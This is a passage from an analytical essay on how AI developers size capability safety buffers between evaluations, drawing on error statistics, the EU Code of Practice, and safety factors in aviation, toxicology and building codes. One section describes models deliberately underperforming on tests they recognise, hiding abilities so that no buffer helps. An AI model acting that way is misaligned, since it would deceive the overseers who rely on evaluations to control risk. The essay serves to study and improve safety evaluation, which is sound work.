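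Miller's formula doesn't work for very small tests. If a model fails all five tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. But a model that would pass 45% of all such tasks still has a 5% chance of failing all five. For this reason, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using intervals based on the central limit theorem (the result that averages of many independent samples follow a normal distribution) for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. It recommends Bayesian intervals and some other classical methods, which are easy to compute and which it found much more reliable. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, calculates how many items a test needs to detect a given difference between two models, including when the same items are hard for both. A company therefore can't justify reporting a result on five tasks without an error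 bar by saying that the statistics are too difficult.

But even a perfect test would not shrink the buffer much if the other errors are large. Suppose the typical errors are 1.3x for measurement, 1.6x for elicitation and 1.5x for forecasts. They combine to about 2x, and a tolerance of 5% requires a buffer of 21x. Removing the measurement error would reduce the buffer only to 19x. If the three errors tended to occur together, perhaps because one team had misunderstood the ability it was testing for, the buffer could be as large as 45x.

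Elicitation error is harder to treat statistically because it mostly goes in one direction. Testers often get less out of a model than it can do, and they can't get more. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it was not then possible to truly put an upper bound on a model's capabilities. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) suggests treating test results as lower bounds and keeping conservative safety margins, which is sensible but doesn't give the size of the margin. If testers miss a factor of 1.5 on average, the whole buffer is multiplied by that factor, so 22x becomes about 32x. A company could estimate the factor by retesting an old model with better techniques, counting only those already available at the time of the first test.

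A company can estimate its forecast error by fitting a trend to its smaller or older models, predicting the next model's score, and recording how far off the prediction was. If the forecasts are good enough, they can replace the formula. Suppose a company tolerates a 5% chance that its model will cross the threshold before the next test. It can continue if it forecasts a 3% chance, but has to act now if it forecasts 8%. The buffer is then the distance from the threshold at which the forecast is 5%.

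Rare behaviours need a different kind of test, because a few hundred test prompts without a harmful answer reveal little about whether a model would help with an attack in one conversation in 100,000. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that for a harm rate of 1%, 299 independent prompts without a harmful answer are enough to keep the chance of wrongly certifying the model below 5%. The number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the harm rate, so a rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000. Kaur compared eight test suites with this standard and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

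In Kaur's analysis, better elicitation adds more evidence than a longer list of prompts, and the strength of that evidence depends on how differently dangerous and safe models respond. A procedure that elicits harmful responses from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones provides as much evidence in one clean run as about 4,400 ordinary prompts would at a harm rate of one in 1,000, but it would provide none if it succeeded equally often against both. For a buffer, the comparison would be between models well below the trigger and models near the threshold, and a test that both kinds fail is useless however many items it has.

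A tester can also extrapolate, by recording how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to each of a few thousand prompts and using the highest of these probabilities to predict the highest among millions of prompts. This works only if the most dangerous prompts follow the same pattern as the ones in the sample.

A harm rate measures how often a model does something, while a capability threshold depends on whether the model can do it at all. One reproducible success shows that a model has the ability. Finding no successes is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, as Kaur also notes, because a capable model may rarely show it. That supports Anthropic's decision to count one success in ten tries as a pass.

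A quantitative risk threshold supplies the last input, the tolerance that determines *z*. Stelling and colleagues give companies credit for a risk tolerance that combines a described scenario with a probability. They gave 10% on this criterion to one framework, which defines severe harm in deaths and dollars but attaches no probability to it. Without a probability, a company cannot choose between the rows of the first table.

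The company also has to decide what the tolerance applies to. A model crosses each capability threshold once, so it is natural to set the tolerance per crossing. With four thresholds and a 5% chance of overshooting each, the chance of overshooting at least one is about 19% if the overshoots are independent. To keep the total at 5%, the company would have to limit the chance for each threshold to about 1.3%, close to the bottom row of the table.

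### The safety margin in the EU's Code of Practice

The European Union has made a safety margin part of its guidance for the most advanced models. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a company that signs the Code sets risk tiers, which it defines in terms of model capabilities and which must be measurable. It then decides whether each risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". The margin must be appropriate for the risk and must take into account limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

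- The sources of risk, for example capability improvements after the time of the assessment.
- The assessment itself, for example under-elicitation or the "historical accuracy of similar assessments".
- The safeguards, for example the possibility that someone circumvents them.

The first two items cover nearly everything in the buffer formula. Capability improvements correspond to *G* and *P*, and under-elicitation to *e*. A company needs a record of historical accuracy to estimate its errors, so in this respect the Code calls for calibration more directly than the companies' own frameworks do. The item on safeguards has no counterpart in the formula, which concerns only when the alarm goes off.

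But the Code does not specify the size of the margin, a tolerance or a calculation method. Its glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose. Companies may also express their risk estimates qualitatively, with a label such as "moderate", and nobody can calculate *z* from a label. A company could probably comply with a 6x buffer, a 22x buffer or a written explanation that gives no number.

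The Code has stricter requirements for justification. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a company's framework to describe and justify the points at which it will run lighter tests between full assessments. Those points can be defined by time or training compute, among other things. A company could therefore no longer state "every 4x" without giving a reason. Before a company puts a model on the market, it must also send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies why the risks are acceptable and details the safety margin and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For each type of risk that has tiers, the framework must estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution. A company that chooses a distribution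 has most of what it needs to derive a buffer.

These requirements answer the complaint that the numbers are unexplained, but mainly for the regulator. Companies publish only summaries of the framework and the report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so outsiders may never see how large a margin is. It is also uncertain whether the AI Office can judge the margin. When the Code came out, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter warned that it was "nobody's job" at the Office to scan the frontier of AI development and think through what it meant for the Office's work.

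Signing the Code is voluntary, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that compliance creates a presumption that a company meets the corresponding legal obligations. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date the European Commission could start enforcing those obligations. Leaving the size of the margin vague may have been the right choice in 2025, since any number the drafters picked would have had the same problem as 6x. But it means the standard for an appropriate margin will depend on what the AI Office accepts in practice.

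### Rare crossings, sudden gains and hidden ability

The most basic objection to all of these calculations is that dangerous thresholds are rarely crossed. To show directly, with 95% confidence, that a buffer fails less than 5% of the time, a company would need 59 crossings in a row without an overshoot, and for 1% it would need 299. No company will ever have such a record for dangerous abilities. A company could instead collect that many crossings from harmless skills, such as playing a board game or translating a rare language, and check how often its buffer would have failed. This evidence would be far better than none, but nobody knows whether dangerous skills improve in the same way.

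Having few observations also makes the buffer larger. Suppose a company has only three past errors, their typical size is a factor of 2, and the company assumes that errors are normally distributed with no bias in either direction. Three errors give a poor estimate of the true spread, so the standard correction (Student's t-distribution) raises the multiplier for a 1% tolerance from 2.33 to 4.54. This increases the buffer in the worked example from 35x to about 160x. For a 10% tolerance, the buffer increases only from 17x to 22x.

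If the errors have fat tails, meaning that very large errors are more common than under a normal distribution, strict tolerances require even larger buffers. A company can study the ordinary errors that mostly determine the buffer for a 10% tolerance, but it has probably never seen the extreme errors that determine the buffer for 1% or less. A claim to have achieved 0.1% would therefore deserve little trust.

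Gains may also come abruptly. The formula treats post-training gains as a steady 1.73x with some spread around it, but a single technique can be worth 20x on a narrow task. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such a technique appears between two tests and replaces the usual gain. With a typical error of 2x, the 22x buffer would then fail about 14% of the time, and keeping failures to 5% would take a buffer of about 80x. Once the chance of a jump exceeds the tolerated chance of error, the buffer has to be large enough to cover the jump. Testing twice as often may be less burdensome, since it roughly halves the chance that a jump falls between two tests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends scoring partial progress instead of a simple pass or fail, which could also reveal that a model is missing only one piece of a dangerous ability.

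Deliberate underperformance is a worse problem, because no buffer is large enough to solve it. A model that recognizes a test and tries to hide an ability can choose its own score. If the company lowers the trigger from 50% to 10%, the model can lower its score from 40% to 5%. More tasks don't help either. Kaur observes that when a model uses a single strategy for everything it takes to be a test, that one choice limits the information from all the tests together. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that a misaligned model at the level after ASL-3 might be aware enough to conceal its capabilities under some testing regimes.

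Companies that sign the EU's Code must use elicitation methods that minimize this risk, such as fine-tuning. Anthropic's 2023 protocol already called for training the model on tasks similar to those in the test, which makes it harder for a model to hold back. The company has to test how well this works against a capable model that is trying to hide its abilities before any of the error terms in the formula are much use.

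## Justifying a buffer by response time, cost or convention

A company that can't yet measure its own errors may still be able to justify a particular buffer by how long its tests take, what a pause would cost, or how other industries set their margins.

### Growth while the company responds

Many drivers use a buffer that depends on response time. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) discusses the rule that a driver on a highway should stay three seconds behind the car in front. Two seconds is arguably too short because reaction times vary widely, three is safe enough to make four unnecessary, and nobody could apply a rule of 2.9999 seconds. Three is a round number, but facts about brakes and reactions support it. The following distance also increases with speed, from about 42 metres at 50 kilometres an hour to 83 metres at 100. A fixed 6x buffer is more like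 a rule to stay 50 metres behind at any speed.

An AI company responds by finishing its tests and putting safeguards in place. Suppose it tests every three months, takes a month to run the tests and needs another three months to build the safeguards. In the worst case, its model fell just short of the evaluation trigger in the last round. If the company keeps training throughout, the buffer has to cover seven months of growth, which is 8x at the trend rate. If the safeguards are already built, the company can switch them on when the results arrive, so the buffer has to cover only four months of growth, or 3.3x.

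| What the company does after the alarm | Buffer at the trend rate | Buffer at double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Switches on safeguards it already has | 3.3x | 11x |
| Pauses training for three months to build them | 4.3x | 19x |
| Keeps training for three months while it builds them | 8x | 63x |

The middle row is higher than the top one because a pause doesn't stop people from finding better ways to use the paused model, which add about 1.3x in three months. None of these figures includes a margin for error, which would come on top, as in the buffer formula.

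Anthropic's first policy fits the middle row. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to keep serving customers with models that had already passed their tests, so it didn't need a buffer long enough to cover the safeguard work. Since February 2026 it has promised to delay development only in certain competitive situations, which moves it closer to the bottom row. Anthropic no longer states a buffer, even though a company that gives up pausing needs a larger one to get the same protection.

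The assumption of three months for safeguards is probably optimistic. Anthropic had already begun work on ASL-3 security in September 2023, and first released a model under the ASL-3 safeguards 20 months later. At the trend rate, effective compute grows about 370x in that time. Twenty months overstates the time needed, since Anthropic had no dangerous model that required it to hurry, but even 10 months would require a buffer of about 19x for the safeguard work alone. Anthropic also warned that meeting the higher levels might take research breakthroughs. Companies can't plan when those will happen, so at those levels a company has to be willing to pause, whatever its buffer.

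A buffer built this way at least has an explanation, and it is much less underdetermined than 6x. Once a company has stated its interval, its testing time and its safeguard time, the calculation gives 8x rather than 20x. The calibration complaint remains, because the calculation doesn't give a failure rate. The unit complaint also remains in part. Months measure the company's own work well, but converting them into a distance from a dangerous ability still requires an estimate of how fast that ability grows.

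A company could also lower its estimate of how long the safeguard work takes if the buffer became inconvenient. Timed drills would make this harder, because they would leave a record that managers couldn't easily revise after a real alarm. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to document and test its internal procedures, including pausing training after a warning sign. It also used response-time reasoning there when it committed to fixing newly discovered vulnerabilities promptly, for example within half the time someone would realistically need to use them to cause a catastrophe. One half is a convention, but the deadline gets shorter when the danger is more urgent.

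### Weighing a pause against an overshoot

The second approach derives the error tolerance from costs. Let *p* be the probability that a model will overshoot if training continues. Continuing then has an expected cost of *p* × C(overshoot). A pause is wasted only if the model would not have overshot, so pausing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C(pause), where C(pause) is the cost of a needless pause. The two are equal when

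*p* = C(pause) / (C(pause) + C(overshoot))

The company should pause if the probability of an overshoot is above its tolerance, and otherwise continue. If an overshoot is 1,000 times as bad as a needless pause, the tolerance is 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%.

In the previous section's worked example (4x from training, six months of new techniques and a typical error of 2x), a tolerance of 0.1% requires a buffer of about 59x. The buffer would be 17x if an overshoot were only ten times as costly, and 91x if it were 10,000 times as costly. A thousandfold difference in the assumed cost would therefore change the buffer only about fivefold. This holds only if the errors follow a normal distribution.

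The ratio of 1,000 is hard to justify. Suppose a catastrophe costs $500 billion, which fits Anthropic's 2023 definition, and a needless pause costs $1 billion. If one overshoot in ten leads to a catastrophe, an overshoot costs $50 billion on average, and the tolerable chance of overshooting is 2%. If one in a thousand does, an overshoot costs $500 million on average and the tolerable chance rises to 67%, so the company should continue even when it will probably overshoot. Even if every overshoot led to a catastrophe, the ratio would be only 500. A ratio of 1,000 therefore requires cheaper pauses or worse disasters. Assuming worse disasters is reasonable, since Anthropic noted that the worst catastrophes could far exceed its definition, but the result then depends on the least predictable events.

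The buffer also depends on who weighs pauses against overshoots. A company pays for its own pauses, while most of the harm from an overshoot would fall on other people. If the company counted only a tenth of that harm, the ratio would fall from 1,000 to 100, the tolerance would become 1% and the buffer would become 35x. This is a good reason to have someone else choose the tolerance. Anderson-Samways and colleagues want a government or industry body to develop standard risk thresholds for these policies. In construction, the people who write structural codes have to answer "How safe is safe enough?" on behalf of society as a whole, according to NIST, the US standards institute.

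The cost of a pause also depends on what competitors do. Anthropic allowed for this in 2023 by reserving the right to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In the formula, C(pause) would then include the harm that the rogue state could do while Anthropic paused. But a company can make a weaker version of this argument about any rival.

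Clausen and Cantwell give general reasons to doubt that people can choose margins by calculation, which requires known probabilities, comparable values, and enough time and money. They therefore distinguish a method for making decisions from a standard for judging them. A tester with results due on Friday can't estimate how much harm a catastrophe would do and will do better with a fixed rule. But a board or a regulator can use the cost formula to check whether the fixed rule is sensible, and a rule that implied a tolerance of 40% would be hard to defend.

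The calibration of the 6x buffer lacks both an acceptable chance of overshoot and an estimate of the actual chance. Costs can be used to set the acceptable chance, but not to estimate the actual one.

### The step that crosses the line

In the discussion below *Vaniver's thoughts on Anthropic's RSP*, a forum post about the 2023 policy, Vaniver called buffers helpful but doubted that any buffer could settle the matter, because some step will still take a model from ASL-2 to ASL-3 wherever Anthropic puts the alarm. Vaniver expected Anthropic's researchers to one day put a 10% chance on the next 4x step producing a model that the evaluations would classify as ASL-3. Vaniver wasn't sure what Anthropic would or should do then, whether 10% was low enough to proceed, or what the drawbacks of being "early" would be.

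The cost formula gives a partial answer. Vaniver's 10% is the chance of setting off the alarm, not of passing the capability threshold itself. If it were the chance of passing the threshold, Anthropic should proceed only if an overshoot was less than nine times as bad as a needless pause, which is hard to believe. Suppose the buffer really is 6x and Anthropic's growth forecasts are typically off by a factor of 2. The chance that the same step carries the model past the threshold is then only about 1 in 18,000. With a typical error of 3x, it is about 1 in 550, which exceeds a tolerance of 0.1%. With a 2x buffer, it is about 1 in 90 even if the typical error is 2x. Anthropic couldn't confidently predict its buffers, so in practice it couldn't have told these cases apart.

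Vaniver preferred the transition to happen in a company that already had ASL-3 security. Presuming that the next model is ASL-2 conveniently lets a company keep roughly its current security, but if tests then show that the model is dangerous, it may be too late to secure it, even if training stops at once. The pause could also reveal that the company has a model worth stealing and poor security.

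This suggests that a company facing the 10% can install the safeguards early and keep training, which costs less than pausing. It will need most of them eventually, so the main added costs are paying for them sooner and working under stricter security for longer. If these come to a tenth of the cost of a needless pause, the formula lowers the tolerance about tenfold, from 0.1% to 0.01%. A company should therefore start installing safeguards long before pausing is justified.

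A commenter replied to Vaniver that companies which specifically test for signs of a dangerous ability should be able to notice them before the ability appears. Vaniver asked how likely that was, and the commenter answered that more sensitive tests could make the probability almost arbitrarily high, so this was an engineering problem and not a flaw in the policy's core assumption. That is right about noise in the tests, though more sensitive tests also produce more false alarms. It is less convincing for abilities that appear suddenly, which were Vaniver's main worry, because even a sensitive test needs an early sign to detect.

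Stating a buffer is also useful regardless of how good the tests are. Every company that trains larger models accepts some chance of crossing a capability threshold, whether or not it has a buffer. A stated buffer makes that choice explicit, because others can then ask what chance it implies. Anthropic's 6x buffer made the choice only partly explicit, because Anthropic didn't say what chance it would accept, but critics could examine that number more easily than the word "sufficiently".

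Vaniver also questioned how much a company gains by going right up to the threshold. If the plan is to stop there while people work on safety, stopping with a model just below ASL-3 may not be much better than stopping with the models of 2023. A company that sees it this way loses little by pausing and should set a very low tolerance, but Anthropic's business depends on the opposite view.

### Aircraft, chemicals and buildings

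Engineers and toxicologists have used fixed margins for decades, and some of those margins began with little more support than 6x had. An aircraft's structure must be able to carry 1.5 times its limit load, the greatest load engineers expect in service. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, find no single origin for the number. In the early 1920s the factor was nominally 2. The US Air Corps formally introduced 1.5 in 1930, at first only for loads on the tail, and made it a general design requirement in 1934. By then, engineers had noticed that aircraft with an implied factor of 1.5 were flying safely. US law now requires the 1.5 factor.

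Some engineers believe that the factor of 1.5 comes from aluminium, as the ratio between the stress that breaks it and the stress that bends it permanently. Zipay and colleagues reject this because the Air Corps had already set the factor for tails when it began using the alloy, and other materials of the period had ratios from 1.25 to 1.85. People can therefore come up with a plausible derivation for a number that was chosen for other reasons. The charitable derivation of 6x, from quarterly tests and a month of testing, may be another example.

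The factor of 1.5 stands out because of the evidence that came later. Zipay and colleagues list seven airliners that broke up after loads exceeded the design limit, and three that survived such loads. One of the survivors, a Boeing 727, lost about 34,000 feet in 63 seconds in 1979 and still landed without a death. Engineers can also estimate the effect of changing the factor. Zipay and colleagues offer a simple model in which loads follow a normal distribution and every structure fails at exactly its design strength. If the limit load is three standard deviations above the mean, a factor of 1.5 leaves about a 3 in a million chance that a load exceeds the strength. A factor of 1.4 leaves about a 13 in a million chance and saves 4% of the structural weight. They warn against relying on this model alone, but it gives anyone who wants to lower the factor a rough estimate of the added risk and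 the weight saved.

The factor of 1.5 also covers only unexpectedly high loads, the bending they cause, and parts that are slightly thin but within tolerance. According to Zipay and colleagues, it doesn't cover mistakes in the analysis, poor design, variation in materials or manufacturing errors, which engineers have to control separately. Anthropic's single 6x buffer had to cover testing time, mid-training tests and elicitation, whereas an aircraft engineer would probably ask for a separate allowance for each.

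Toxicology is a less encouraging precedent. To find a safe daily dose for people, regulators traditionally take the highest dose that had no observable effect on laboratory animals and divide it by 100. Lehman and Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed this in 1954, according to *Current practice and recommendations for advancing how human variability and susceptibility are considered in chemical risk assessment*. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013) describes the 100 as arbitrarily set. In 1957 an international expert committee endorsed it as adequate "in the absence of any evidence to the contrary". The committee meant it to cover differences between species, disease, uncertainty about how much people eat, and additives that strengthen each other's effects.

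Toxicologists later changed their reasons for the factor of 100 but kept the number. By the early 1980s, they had dropped the allowance for mixtures and explained the 100 as a factor of ten for differences between animals and people, multiplied by another ten for differences among people. In 1993 the toxicologist Andrew Renwick split each ten into two smaller factors, using data on a handful of drugs and a sweetener. His data could have supported a factor of ten for just one of the four parts. As Martin and colleagues recount, he chose values that multiplied to 100 so that the scheme "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants".

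Later researchers tried to find out how much protection the factors give. Martin and colleagues put the generally accepted level of risk at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. *Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks* (Nielsen, Heiger-Bernays and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2018 analysis of more than 600 chemicals. At 95% confidence, most of the official safe doses carried a risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Some carried a risk below 1 in 10,000, and the highest risk was 62%. The effects ranged widely in severity, so a high risk doesn't always mean a serious danger. Still, similar rules of division had produced risks that differed more than 6,000-fold. The protection from a 6x buffer could easily vary in the same way between biology and hacking without anyone noticing.

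It took so long to find this out partly because harm from chemicals is hard to see. A slightly unsafe food additive causes a few more cases of a common illness, which are harder to notice than a plane breaking up. Clausen and Cantwell therefore call any verdict of "sufficiently safe" provisional when it rests on such a factor. *The Future of Uncertainty Factors With In Vitro Studies Using Human Cells* calls it a misconception that the factors are arbitrary, and quotes a maxim against seeking more exactness than a subject permits. This is a fair answer to why the factor is 100 and not 90, but it doesn't address how often a factor of 100 fails.

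Structural engineers went furthest in replacing judgement with calculation. Modern building codes multiply each load by a factor above one, typically 1.2 for a building's own weight and 1.6 for the load on its floors, and multiply the strength of each part by a factor below one. Each factor reflects how uncertain the load or strength is (Larsen and Raju, *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach*). In the United States, Galambos, Ellingwood and colleagues (*Probability Based Load Criteria*, 1982) chose a statistical method and collected data on loads and materials. In the companion paper, Ellingwood, MacGregor and colleagues (1982) computed the factors by constrained optimization, searching for the best values within set limits.

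Even here, the target came partly from convention. Larsen and Raju explain that the code writers aimed for about the same reliability as existing structures, with less variation from one structure to the next. To set that target, the code writers measured how safe accepted buildings were. This works only where people have lived with the old buildings long enough to know they are acceptably safe.

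Engineers have long argued over whether such calculations should replace safety factors. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that a single value of a safety factor has engineering significance only as a summary of a statistical distribution, and that the probability of failure should take its place. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that engineers need both. Probabilities help them set priorities and compare safety measures, but most applications involve too much uncertainty to give an objective probability of failure. They consider safety factors indispensable for dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

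Nobody can yet estimate the probability of harm from dangerous AI abilities, so Doorn and Hansson's argument is a good defence of having a buffer at all. It doesn't justify choosing 6x over 3x or 60x. It also weakens the demand for calibration, because a company can't calibrate against an unknown probability. But the company could still estimate parts of the problem, such as the noise in its tests, and its ignorance about the rest would be a reason for a larger buffer.

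### Whether AI buffers could earn the same trust

When the reasons for a buffer don't single out one number, a convention makes the choice harmless, as it does for speed limits and the 5% significance level. If every company used a 6x buffer, outsiders could compare them, and a company that wanted to change its buffer would have to explain why it was departing from the norm. But the 1.5 factor is more than a convention, and AI developers lack most of what made it so.

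AI companies have no record of failures comparable to aviation's. Airlines fly many copies of the same design, and Larsen and Raju give a commercial aircraft a typical design life of 75,000 flights. An AI company trains a few frontier models a year, and if one overshoots its buffer, there may be no visible effect.

AI developers also lack an equivalent of a stable material. Aerospace engineers test samples of an alloy until they have statistical limits for its strength, and those limits still apply to the next aircraft made from it. AI developers change their training methods with almost every model, and reasoning models altered the pace of progress within months.

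Spacecraft are a closer comparison than airliners, because engineers build few of each design and know less about the conditions they will meet. Larsen and Raju, both at NASA, report that engineers customarily multiply the loads for early designs by an extra uncertainty factor of at least 1.5. They call the practice "empirical, arbitrary" and wasteful of weight. Unlike Anthropic's 6x, though, this factor shrinks as engineers check their models against tests, and they can remove it once they have built and verified the structure. Larsen and Raju also describe an alternative, in which engineers vary the uncertain properties by, say, 15% in each direction and design for the whole range of results. An AI company could do the same with its assumptions about growth and elicitation, and publish the resulting range of buffers.

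Engineers can also apply a safety factor to cases its original justification doesn't cover. Zipay and colleagues found engineers using a factor of 2 as a reason not to test spacecraft parts at all. Various programs had permitted it for particular untested parts, and it gradually became a general rule. They call this unacceptable, since a high factor can't make up for a bad design. Google's 6x may have a similar history, and a large buffer would be an equally poor reason to accept weak tests.

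Outside regulators are the third missing element, though this is changing slowly. Aviation authorities enforce a specific number, whereas the EU's Code of Practice requires a safety margin from its signatories but doesn't specify the size. Anderson-Samways and colleagues recommended in 2024 that outsiders verify individual test results from ASL-3 onwards, in addition to the methods. Without outside verification, each company would check its own compliance with a shared 6x convention.

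AI developers do have some advantages. They can retest an old model repeatedly, whereas an engineer can break a wing only once. They can also train series of small models cheaply. Anthropic's first policy already included something like an accident investigation. After an overshoot, the company would conduct a detailed post-mortem and update the policy to make a repeat less likely.

Near misses could supply part of the missing record. After the first Space Shuttle flight, inspectors found a buckled strut, which showed that the engines' ignition had shaken the craft in an unexpected way, and NASA changed the launch procedure. The equivalent for AI is a round of tests in which the model's abilities had grown much more than forecast, or in which better elicitation later revealed an ability the first testers had missed. If five companies each tested quarterly and shared the results, they would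 have 20 rounds a year. If neither growth nor a missed ability used up the buffer in any of those rounds, and the rounds were independent, the results would show with 95% confidence that the buffer is used up less than about 14% of the time. That would help rule out a very bad buffer, but showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 rounds, or 150 years.

Tests on harmless skills would be faster. Toxicology gives some idea of how far to trust such stand-ins, because it uses laboratory animals in place of people. Martin and colleagues cite a comparison of 61 cancer drugs. For 37% of them, the dose that killed a tenth of the mice was more than ten times the highest dose that patients could tolerate. With dogs, this was true of only 3%. Larger animals tend to be more sensitive, which explains part of the gap, and cancer drugs aren't typical chemicals. But a tenfold margin that looks fairly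 safe with one stand-in can fail more than a third of the time with another.

In AI, a harmless skill used as a stand-in for a dangerous one should therefore share its structure. Planning a long laboratory procedure with a harmless microbe is probably a better stand-in for weapons work than playing a board game. Toxicologists could rank mice and dogs as stand-ins for humans only because they had human results for the same drugs. To rank harmless skills the same way, AI developers would need at least a few dangerous abilities whose growth they had tracked closely from well below the threshold to well above it, and the early ones might mislead them about later ones. Vaniver worried that Anthropic's approach could succeed in the step from ASL-2 to ASL-3, give everyone the impression that the system works, and then fail at the next step, when models might be able to disempower humanity.
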